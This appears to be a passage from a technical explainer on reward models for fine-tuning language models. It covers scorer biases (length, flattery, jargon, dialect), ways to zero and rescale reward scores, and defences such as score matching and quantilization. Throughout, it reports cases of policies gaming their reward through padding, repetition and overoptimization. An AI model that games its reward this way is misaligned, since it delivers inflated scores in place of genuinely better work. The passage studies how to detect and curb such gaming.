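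A scorer also needs to be tested on pairs where it can't find the preferred text just by detecting which one a human wrote. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduced the Writing Quality benchmark, which combines 4,729 judgments, most of them by experts, from five datasets. It includes pairs of two human texts and pairs of two machine texts, which allow this test, as well as pairs with one of each. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each scorer agreed with the label; guessing would give 50%.

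| Scorer | One human, one machine text (Synthetic Mirror) | Two human texts (Style Mimic) | Average of all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 40.9% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Skywork reward model | 90.3% | 34.0% | 60.5% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100% | 47.3% | 65.0% |
| WQRM | 99.8% | 67.3% | 74.3% |

Pangram only estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Its perfect score in the first column means that the human text was the right answer in every pair of human and machine texts, so GPT-4o chose the machine text more than 92% of the time. Pangram would pass a crude test of whether a scorer favors good human writing, but it does no better than chance at choosing between two human texts. By contrast, OpenAI's o1 agreed with the experts on two human texts about as often as any scorer, but it usually picked the machine text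 over the human one. A scorer can therefore judge between human texts accurately and still be unfair to human writing when comparing it with machine writing.

The Skywork result suggests that findings about one type of scorer may not hold for another. In mixed pairs, this reward model mostly chose the human text, while GPT-4o almost never did. Skywork had scored 93% on RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, but scored only 60.5% here.

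### Training a better scorer from expert edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained WQRM, the Writing Quality Reward Model in the last row, on 1,000 pairs, each a machine-written paragraph and its edited version. The pairs came from a set of 1,282 paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, needless explanation and similar faults, and had rated from 1 to 10 before and after editing. WQRM was trained to pick the edited version and to predict the ratings. The two versions share a topic and most of their wording, so the scorer has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from than it would if the texts were unrelated.

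To check the scores, nine experienced writers ranked three versions of each of 100 passages: a first draft, a random machine edit, and the edit with the highest WQRM score out of 20 candidates. Their preferences matched the scores 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than 1 point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when the difference was at most half a point, and 80% of the time when it was above 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 3-point lead would imply a 95% win rate. WQRM's 1-to-10 scale doesn't follow that formula, so a developer would have to use measured rates like these to convert its scores into win rates.

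But all three versions were written by machines, so this study does not test how WQRM treats human writing. For that, Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained it on 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, which they scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by students in graduate writing programs, which they scored 7.5. The retrained version gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts 4.8 to 6.6. This gap also appeared in texts outside the training set, but it should not be used as evidence that the scorer is fair, because the researchers partly created it by choosing the training scores.

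Expert readers are also an imperfect standard. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors marked weak passages in news articles and short answers, and judged whether each text as a whole was "slop", a common term for low-quality machine writing. They often marked the same passages, but their overall verdicts agreed about as often as chance would predict. They also marked passages in human-written articles, so writing like a person is not the same as writing well. A fairness test needs several readers for each pair, and they should judge which text better serves the task, not which one sounds human.

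### Length and format

When the predicted and observed win rates disagree, the next step is to find which feature is responsible, starting with length. In Li and colleagues' early experiments, models without a length limit wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, and tended to score higher because of it. Laurito and colleagues also had to restrict the length of machine-written abstracts.

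Controlled edits can separate the effect of length from that of quality. A person changes one thing in a text, the scorer rates both versions, and blind readers choose between them. Stiennon and colleagues made several such edits to their summaries. When they swapped people's roles, so that the wrong person did or suffered something, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so its scores clearly depended on more than style.

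Their labellers also made small changes that improved a summary. The reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The gap was wider when the improvement shortened the summary, at 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, which shows the bias against shorter text mentioned earlier. A concise human reference would therefore tend to get too low a score, even from a reward model that looks almost as accurate as people overall.

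Deliberately bad edits can also test a scorer. Stiennon and colleagues shuffled the first three sentences of a post, and the reward model scored the original order higher 75.5% of the time. It scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. Smaller edits can test how small a difference in quality a scorer detects. Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the professional writers' corrections one at a time, about eight per passage, and WQRM's median score rose by 0.2 with each.

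An edit can change more than intended, especially when a language model makes it. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite a response to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any trace of rewriting should be present in both. They did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature and three human votes on each pair.

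Across four reward models and three language-model judges, the scorer's preference differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, disagreement was highest on jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. Language-model judges chose the flattering response about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Such scorers put a human expert who answers plainly and specifically, without flattery, at a disadvantage.

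Lists turned out differently. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people in only about 15% of these cases, so people must usually have preferred the list too. A strong preference for a feature is unfair only to the extent that readers don't share it. If the instructions kept lists out of the human references, the remedy is to apply the same formatting rules to the human and model text rather than change the reward model.

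Some of these preferences come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the four reward models, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled as worse, but the models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

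### Dialect

An overall comparison can also miss unfairness toward one group of writers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. A rule-based program converted 1,843 RewardBench prompts into the dialect, along with a better and a worse response to each. All 17 models picked the better response less often after the conversion, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

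In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. A reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but to a response that revealed a PIN when the same exchange was in African American Language. All 17 models also scored mainstream English responses higher than versions converted to African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

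The results for text by real people were mixed. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly social media posts paired with mainstream English versions that people had written. Six reward models significantly favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts and were unlike ordinary chatbot responses, which could explain why the results differed from those for converted text. The conversion program may also produce slightly unnatural text, leading the reward models to score it lower. Speakers of the dialect had judged the program's rules accurate, but raters gave the pronunciation-based spellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

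If a bias appears only in machine-edited text, the mixed result is a reason to try edits made by people before blaming the scorer. It is also a reason to report the fairness test separately for each group of reference writers. If one writer in ten uses a dialect and the reward model scores those texts one point too low, the human average falls by only 0.1 points. Few tests would detect that drop, yet every reference gap for those writers' prompts would be wrong by one point. Edits can only check features that somebody has already thought of, although automated searches for scorer flaws can suggest others.

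## Setting the zero and spread of the scale

A developer who has sound human-written references and a reward model that scores them fairly can set the zero of the scale at the references' average score. This takes one pass over the references and no further training. It makes scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the reward model.

### Zeroing on human references

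Stiennon and colleagues describe this step in a single sentence, but Huang and colleagues explain how it works in practice:

1. Finish training the reward model and freeze its weights.
2. Score every prompt in the fine-tuning data together with its human reference, reading the score at the end-of-text marker.
3. Take the mean of these scores.
4. Subtract the mean from the bias of the reward model's last layer.

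The last layer computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers in which the network encodes the prompt and response, w is a list of weights, and b is the bias, a single number that the layer adds to every score. Suppose the references average 4.8. Lowering b by 4.8 moves their average to 0 and every other score down by the same amount. Because the correction is now part of the model, nobody has to remember to apply it later.

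Huang and colleagues had 116,722 references, so the sampling error in the mean is tiny. Even if the scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, the standard error is about 0.006 points. Weak references or a biased scorer can easily shift the zero by a hundred times that amount.

### Other places to put the zero

Other methods choose a different zero, and some of them also change the spread:

| Method | Texts that average 0 | Effect on the spread | When developers apply it |
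|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | Human-written responses | None | Once, after reward model training |
| Starting-model samples | Responses from the starting model | Standard deviation becomes 1 | Each time they train the reward model |
| Batch statistics | The policy's current responses | Standard deviation becomes 1 | At every training step |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | Responses in the training comparisons, roughly | Discourages extreme scores | During reward model training |

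In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalized scores on samples from the starting model. In some experiments they kept collecting labels while the policy trained, and they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random last layer. They needed a common scale because the policy's reward could otherwise have jumped at each retraining even if its text had not changed.

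In a 2023 reconstruction of the code for that project, Huang and colleagues give the formulas:

gain = 1 / SD

bias = −gain × mean

normalized score = gain × raw score + bias

If the starting model's responses average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −2. A raw score of 7 then becomes 1.5, the number of standard deviations it lies above the starting model's average. This scale shows how far a policy's scores have moved since training began, but not how they compare with the scores of human-written text, which might average 0.5 or 3 on the same scale.

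Dividing by the standard deviation, like any rescaling, changes the win rates that the scores imply, so anyone who wants to predict a win rate has to undo the division first. In this example, the division also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the score. Maximizing r/2 − β × log ratio gives the same policy as maximizing r − 2β × log ratio, so halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. A given value of β therefore has a similar effect in two projects only if their scores have a similar spread.

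*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a version that uses the policy's own responses. At each step, the developer subtracts the current batch's mean from each score and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which makes the updates less noisy. A running mean and standard deviation over many batches would also do this, and the zero would move more slowly. With both methods, the policy's average stays near 0 whether its writing improves or collapses, so the developer also has to record the raw scores to compare them with those of human text.

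The sum-to-zero penalty works earlier, while the reward model is still learning. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the network's internal values too far apart, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows. They add a term to counter this:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

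They trained a reward model this way on the data used to train the Skywork reward model, and compared it with the original on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. At the strongest setting, accuracy on pairs with subtle differences rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 70.1% and 70.0%. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, which shifting every score equally can't change, so the penalty must have changed how the model ranks responses as well as where its zero lies.

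Hong and colleagues then used a milder setting to train a small policy. Its responses were about 40% shorter than those of a policy trained against the ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares responses with a baseline model's, its length-adjusted win rate was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy. The reduction in length is the more impressive result, since the win rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

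It is unclear whether such penalties help in general. *BaseReward* (2025), a project on reward models that judge images as well as text, tested a similar penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair, with weights up to 0.1, and left it out of its default recipe. Even with the penalty, a developer would still need to subtract the average score of the human-written text afterwards, because the responses in training comparisons come largely from models.

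### The average reference or the one on the same prompt

Zeroing subtracts the same number from every score, while the reference gap subtracts the score of the human response to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues' post about the man who has fallen in love with a friend shows how much the two can differ. A reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored the post author's own summary and summaries by three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. One was the starting model. Another was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, and the third with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

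| Summary | Score | Reference gap | Implied preference over the human summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | −1.66 | 0 | – |
| Starting model | −3.42 | −1.76 | 15% |
| PPO | 2.87 | 4.53 | 99% |
| DPO | 1.35 | 3.01 | 95% |

The DPO figures are the least reliable because Huang and colleagues print the DPO summary without an end-of-text marker. If the marker was also missing when they scored the summary, its score of 1.35 is not valid.

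If the reward model had already been zeroed, the average human reference scores 0 and this one is 1.66 points below average. The author may have written an unusually poor summary, or this post may have a constant that lowers the score of every summary of it, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. The PPO summary is 2.87 points above the average reference and 4.53 above the one for its own post.

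Putting the 2.87 into the Bradley–Terry formula gives 95%, which does not predict any choice a labeller could make, because the average reference is not a summary of this post. The same mistake would give the DPO summary 79% instead of 95%, and the starting model's summary 3% instead of 15%.

The zero of the scale can be set by subtracting either the mean score of all human references in the dataset or the score of the reference for the same prompt. The dataset mean averages out differences between writers, but subtracting it leaves a prompt-specific constant in each score. Subtracting the same-prompt reference score removes that constant, but the result then depends partly on who happened to write the reference.

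The two methods give the same average over a set of prompts if the human mean is computed from references for those same prompts, because the average gap is then the policy's average score minus the human average. The predicted win rate still has to be computed from the individual gaps. Suppose a policy leads by 4 points on one prompt and trails by 2 on another. The formula would convert its average lead of 1 point to a 73% win rate, but the preferences implied by the two gaps are 98% and 12%, which average 55%.

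### Why zeroing does not prevent overoptimization

The training algorithm doesn't treat a score of "3 points above people" as a warning, though a reader might. Rafailov and colleagues proved that subtracting the same number from every score on a prompt doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to P_start × e^(r/β).

Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, the reward model scores them 2 and 7, and β is 1. The two terms are 0.9 × e² = 6.7 and 0.1 × e⁷ = 109.7, so the best policy gives the padded answer 94% of the time. If the developer subtracts a human reference's score of 2 from both scores, the terms become 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8, and the best policy still gives the padded answer 94% of the time.

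The proof holds for any number that doesn't depend on the policy's response, so it covers both the dataset mean and the score of a human reference on the same prompt. Using more or better references doesn't help, because the policy gains as much from an additional point above the human level as from one below it.

Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Two of their 1-billion-parameter policies moved very far from the starting model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, even though the procedure zeroed the reward on human references. Both policies earned a higher training reward, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time.

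### Where the zero does matter

The proof only holds if the subtraction affects every response on a prompt equally, and a fixed penalty breaks this condition. Huang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that lacked an end-of-text marker, because the reward model's score for such a response is meaningless. The −1 stays the same when the other scores shift, so the choice of zero determines how severe the penalty is. An unfinished response scores about 6 points below ordinary responses if those score around 5, but only about 1 point below if they score around 0.

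A fixed penalty can even reward unfinished responses. In the example above, the starting model's finished summary scored −3.42. With a fixed penalty of −1, the policy would have gained 2.42 points, before the KL penalty, by leaving the summary unfinished. Ziegler and colleagues also used −1, for continuations without a full stop in the right place, but on their scale −1 was one standard deviation below the starting model's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the starting model's responses would score lower than that. Developers who use a fixed penalty should check it against the lowest scores that finished responses receive.

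The zero also determines how a nonlinear transform, such as a sigmoid that flattens out at high values, changes the scores.

Another limit of the proof is that it describes the best possible policy, whereas real training has to find that policy from noisy samples. Imagine a policy that chooses between two answers with equal probability, and a single adjustable number that controls the choice. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each sampled answer changes this number by its score times 0.5 for answer A, or its score times −0.5 for answer B:

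| Score of A | Score of B | Update after sampling A | Update after sampling B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99 | +50.5 | −49.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Both rows favor A equally on average, but with scores near 100, the policy shifts sharply toward whichever answer it samples. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects reduced this problem by normalizing with the score of a human-written response. They interpret that score as a rough, single-sample estimate of the ideal amount to subtract on each prompt.

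PPO reduces the noise with a second network, the value function, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. PPO then reinforces responses that do better than the prediction. Huang and colleagues found that in Ziegler and colleagues' code, the last layer of this network starts with all its weights at 0, so it first predicts a reward of 0 for everything. That suits a scale on which the starting model averages 0. If the starting model averaged 5 instead, early responses would score an average of 5 points above the prediction until the value function learned to predict higher rewards. Stiennon and colleagues avoided most of this problem by copying the reward model's weights into the value function, so the two begin on the same scale.

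A shared zero also helps people compare training runs. Huang and colleagues trained four reward models of each size that differed only in random seed. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the average score on validation data was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. A policy average of 3 could therefore be impressive under one of these models and ordinary under another. If these averages were measured before zeroing, zeroing would remove much of the difference. If they were measured afterward, the models differ in how far they score other summaries from the references, and shifting the scores can't change that.

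### Other meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibrating a reward model" to mean zeroing its scores, but also checking its confidence, correcting for a known bias, or adjusting it to match human rankings of language models. Zeroing does none of the other three, because it leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. To check this, Huang and colleagues used a method from Bai and colleagues. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference between their scores, then calculated how often labellers preferred the higher-scoring response. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, this should happen 73% of the time for a difference of 1 point and 88% for a difference of 2. Accuracy rose with the difference but didn't match the formula. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the validation data is more varied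 than the training data. It includes comparisons between 241 different pairs of policies, while the training data includes only 47.

Labellers' agreement with score differences can be used to check the spread of the scale. If labellers agreed with 2-point differences only 73% of the time, the scores would be twice as far apart as they should be, and halving them would correct the predictions for those pairs. A developer who plans to compare predicted and observed win rates should do this check first.

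Calibration can also mean removing a known bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a score is the sum of a response's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. It estimates the bonus by fitting a smooth curve of score against length across many responses, then subtracts the curve's value from each score. This needs no new labels or training, and 300,000 responses take about 30 seconds on one processor.

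They tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.0 to +9.2. They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for language models. A Llama model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 51.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.8% with uncorrected scores. Much of this gain doesn't require the curve, since subtracting 0.001 points per character brought the win rate to 50.0%.

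The method assumes that response quality is unrelated to length in the data used to fit the curve, which could easily be false for human references. If people write short responses and the policy writes long ones, the curve will treat part of the difference in their scores as an effect of length. The correction will then shrink the reference gap whether the policy's lead comes from padding or from better writing. Fitting the curve separately to human and machine texts would show whether the scorer rewards length equally in both.

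A third use of the word concerns a reward model that overrates one language model's writing. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that several popular reward models gave very high scores to Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model optimized on preference data. The paper compared these scores with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' responses. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, and the difference between two ratings implies a win rate.

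Zhu and colleagues had the overrated model and GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 prompts. They then looked for an offset to add to all of the overrated model's scores, so that

average of sigmoid( overrated model's score + offset − other model's score ) = win rate implied by the Elo ratings

Zhu and colleagues used the corrected scores to decide which response in each pair was better, then trained the reward model further on these pairs. Across five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 0.74 points on average. Further training on the uncorrected pairs raised it by only 0.1 points, so most of the gain came from the correction. The Skywork model had the largest initial mismatch and improved most, by 1.6 points, while the model with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse. They did not test whether the corrected reward models train better policies.

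The same calculation could correct a scorer that underrates human-written text. The human references would replace GPT-4o-mini, and blind votes between human and machine responses would replace the Elo ratings. In the earlier example, where a machine text had a predicted win rate of 70% and an observed rate of 50%, the offset for machine text would be about −0.85 points. Unlike zeroing, the offset changes every reference gap. Because it is an average correction, it would penalize a plain machine response as much as a padded one.

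## Training a policy to match human scores instead of maximizing

Zeroing the scale leaves a policy with the same incentive to keep raising its score. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, changed the incentive itself. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration, gives the highest reward to a response that scores exactly as high as an example response, or demonstration, for the same prompt. With a human reference as the demonstration, the formula is

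reward = −( r(policy's response) − r(human reference) )²

This is the reference gap, squared and made negative, so the best possible reward is 0.

Squaring the difference between the policy's score and the human score changes which policy is best, which subtracting the human score alone can't do. In the earlier example of a plain answer scoring 2 and a padded one scoring 7, maximizing the score raised the padded answer's probability from 10% to 94%. If the human reference scores 2, matching gives the plain answer a reward of 0 and the padded one −25, so the best policy almost never pads.

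Training reaches that policy through many small updates. Rita and colleagues used PPO and compared each reward with the average of its batch, so a response becomes more likely if it beats that average. Suppose the human reference scores 2, and the policy writes two responses early in training and two more later:

| Stage | Score | Matching reward | Compared with the average | Matching makes it | Maximizing makes it |
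|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | −4 | −1.5 | Less likely | Less likely |
| Early | 1 | −1 | +1.5 | More likely | More likely |
| Late | 3 | −1 | +4 | More likely | Less likely |
| Late | 5 | −9 | −4 | Less likely | More likely |

The two methods push the policy in the same direction when scores are below the target and in opposite directions when they are above it. If a batch contained only the responses that score 1 and 5, matching would make the lower-scoring one more likely.

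A target based on a single writer is somewhat arbitrary, but the policy's only input is the prompt, so it can't adjust its response to whoever wrote the reference. The five invented summaries of the beach post scored −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. If each is equally likely to be the reference, a response that scores 0.5, their average, has an expected penalty of 1.0, while one that scores 1.8 has an expected penalty of 2.7. Over many prompts, the policy minimizes its penalty by matching the score that people typically get on that kind of prompt. For the same reason, a developer could replace each reference's score with a prediction made from the prompt. Rita and colleagues suggested this for prompts that nobody has answered, but did not test it.

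### Wikipedia articles and film reviews

The first experiment used predictability as the score. Rita and colleagues gave Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the first 64 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and had it continue the text. A frozen copy of the model scored the continuation by the average log-probability of its tokens. The original text, up to 320 tokens long, served as the human reference.

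Human text averaged −1.95 on this scale, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% per token. The policy trained to maximize the score reached −0.19, or 83% per token, by repeating itself. In an article about the Alexander Briggs House, a historic house, it repeatedly wrote that the design "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House". The policy trained to match human scores averaged −1.94 and wrote varied sentences.

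A larger Llama model then classified 73% of the human articles as written by a person, compared with 33% of the matched articles, 20% of the starting model's and 1% of the maximized ones. The human and matched articles therefore differed greatly in how human they seemed, despite having nearly the same average score. Matching also had little practical advantage here, because the starting model reached the same 33%, at almost the same score, when Rita and colleagues made its choice of tokens slightly less random.

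In the second experiment, the policy received the first ten tokens of a positive film review and wrote the rest. A small classifier scored how positive the result was, and the remainder of the original review was the human reference. The Llama judge again decided whether each review was positive and whether a person had written it:

| Training | Average score | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
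|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| None (starting model) | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Imitating the references | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximizing, no KL penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Maximizing, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Maximizing, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Matching the references | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Unrestrained maximization clearly led to overoptimization, which matching prevented without a KL penalty. Matching also did better than imitation, but maximizing with β = 0.1 did slightly better than matching. The main advantage of matching is that the target is known in advance, whereas Rita and colleagues found good values of β only by training with several.

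### Summaries of the right score and the wrong length

The third experiment returned to Reddit summaries. The policy was Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned on instructions, and a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored its summaries. Here the Llama judge answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary:

| Summaries | Score | Tokens | Good | Accurate | Natural | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
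| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 91% | 80% | 41% |
| Starting model | 0.45 | 115 | 56% | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| Maximizing, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Matching the score | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Matching score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 40% |

Training the policy only to match the score brought it within 0.03 points of the target, but its summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations. Many different texts can score 4.17, and they all earn the same reward. The starting model already wrote long summaries, and the reward did not encourage shorter ones.

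Rita and colleagues then gave the policy a second target, the length of the demonstration. They computed a squared gap for score and another for length, put both on a common scale and added them. This brought the average length down to 39 tokens. The difference from the demonstrations, summed over the judge's four questions, fell from 0.76 to 0.30.

Nearly all of that improvement came from verbosity, the trait closest to the new target. Almost all of the remaining 0.30 comes from questions where the judge rated the policy's summaries higher than the demonstrations, so this measure counts better text as a failure to match. A developer who wants a policy to resemble people in several traits needs a target for each trait, and has to decide which differences from people would be welcome.

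Unrestrained maximization also did no visible harm in this experiment. The policy reached a score of 5.64, and the judge rated its summaries at least as highly as the matched ones. Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been good. The judge may also have missed a decline, since they consider it useful mainly for detecting extreme failures. If the policy's 1.5-point lead over the demonstrations were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict an 82% preference for its summaries. Rita and colleagues didn't collect blind votes, which could have tested that prediction.

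### Who wrote the demonstrations

The demonstrations in the summarization experiment mixed human references with summaries written by language models. Rita and colleagues used the preferred summary from each of about 22,000 pairs in which annotators had been confident of their choice. These pairs come from the project by Stiennon and colleagues, where only about 44% of the final training comparisons included a human reference. Even if annotators had preferred the human reference every time, language models would have written most of the preferred summaries. If annotators preferred it 60% of the time, people wrote only about a quarter of them. The share could be different among the 22,000 pairs, because the filter for confidence may have favored one kind of summary.

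The 4.14 is therefore the average score of winning summaries, which were mostly written by machines. It is probably higher than the average for Reddit users' own summaries. Leakage may have inflated it further, because OpenAssistant trained its reward model on comparisons from the same dataset. A policy that Rita and colleagues trained to imitate the demonstrations scored only 0.03, although its summaries were about the right length.

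This experiment still shows that a policy can hit a target score. The evidence that human-written text makes a useful target comes from the other two experiments. The film reviews were a favorable case because Rita and colleagues used only positive ones as references, so they had already selected the human text for the quality the scorer measured.

### The objection to penalizing better text

The squared penalty treats a response that scores 1 point above the reference the same as one that scores 1 point below. This is reasonable if responses that score higher than human text are usually worse, but often they aren't. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human references 61% of the time. In the film experiment, matching would have penalized the policy with β at 0.1 for scoring half a point above people, even though the judge found its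 reviews just as positive and natural as theirs.

The reward also doesn't specify how a policy should lower its score. A policy that scores too high could remove flattery, but it could also leave out a useful detail or introduce an error, whichever is easier to learn. Matching can therefore directly reward a policy for making good text worse, while a KL penalty makes text worse only as a side effect.

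Better references, such as text by experts, would weaken the objection by raising the target, but a policy that surpassed the experts would still be penalized. The KL penalty has a similar problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it limits how good a policy can become unless its starting model is already good.

The developer could also add a margin to the target, such as 1 point. If several people have answered each prompt, the target could instead be the highest score among their answers, so the margin would reflect how much people differ. Either way, the developer relies on the scorer in a score range that contains less human text.

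A one-sided penalty avoids punishing high scores altogether:

reward = −( r(human reference) − r(policy's response) )² if the response scores lower, and 0 otherwise

In the example with the plain and padded answers, both now get a reward of 0. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives the padded answer 10% of the time, as often as the starting model did. Training no longer encourages padding, but it doesn't discourage it either. Without a KL penalty, nothing corrects a policy that starts to pad for some other reason. This reward is closely related to the ceilings that other methods place on the score.

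More recent work has also favored thresholds over exact targets. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets thresholds for secondary goals, such as harmlessness, and applies them while the model generates text. Responses that score above about −12 on one harmlessness scorer are usually acceptable, so the method only requires a response to pass that level and otherwise tries to improve the response on its main goal. The paper estimates suitable thresholds from GPT-4's judgments, but the scores of human-written references could also be used.

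*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives a threshold mathematically by treating training as a game in which the developer chooses a reward, knowing that the policy will then maximize it while staying close to its starting model. The best reward for the developer only distinguishes responses above a threshold from those below it. The right threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers to the user. It therefore depends on what the policy can achieve, and a human reference would be at the right level only by coincidence. The result also assumes that the developer knows what users value, which an imperfect reward model fails to capture.

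Human text can also improve the reward model instead of setting a target score for the policy. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, 2025) presents a method that learns the reward from demonstrations and preference comparisons together, while training the policy. The method improved most over existing ones when there was much more of one kind of data than the other. The policy has no human score to stay below, and it can still exploit any remaining errors in the reward.

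The choice between these methods depends on whether blind readers prefer responses that outscore the human references by a point. If they usually do, a symmetric penalty discourages real improvements. If they usually dislike those responses, the symmetric penalty is the only one of these methods that pushes the policy's scores back down.

### Quantilization

Matching uses only the score, so it can't exclude a bad response that happens to score near the target. Quantilization also accounts for how unusual a response is. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A q-quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary behavior, such as the responses people would write, ranks those responses by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it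 becomes a maximizer.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing Taylor's work, gives the guarantee:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the ordinary distribution

With q at 0.1, a quantilizer samples only from the top-scoring tenth of human responses, which makes each of those ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If one human response in 1,000 does serious damage, then at most one in 100 of the quantilizer's responses does, even if all the damaging ones have top scores. With q at 0.01 the limit rises to one in ten, and at 0.001 every response could be damaging.

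A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what happens to quality. There are three possible responses. Two are ordinary, with probabilities of 49% each, qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of only 2% and a quality of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest score, 0.64. Quantilizing with different values of q would give these averages:

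| q | Chance of the flawed response | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

As q shrinks, the score keeps rising while quality rises and then falls. Score matching would not help much here. If the human reference scored 0.62, the flawed response would miss the target by just 0.02 and receive a negligible penalty of 0.0004.

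Choosing q means weighing a higher score against possible harm. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary responses do an average of 0.05 points of harm that the score doesn't reflect. The top 10% of responses score 1.75 points above average and do at most 0.5 points of this harm on average, so the net gain is at least 1.25 points. The top 1% score 2.67 points above average, but their average harm could reach 5 points. In practice nobody knows the average harm of ordinary responses, although blind ratings of human references could give a rough estimate.

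Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, is a practical method similar to quantilization. A response can only be picked if the model draws it, so both its probability and the expected harm are at most n times what they would be in a single draw. A quantilizer with the same limit gets higher scores. With a limit of 10, its average response is at the 95th percentile of the starting distribution, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

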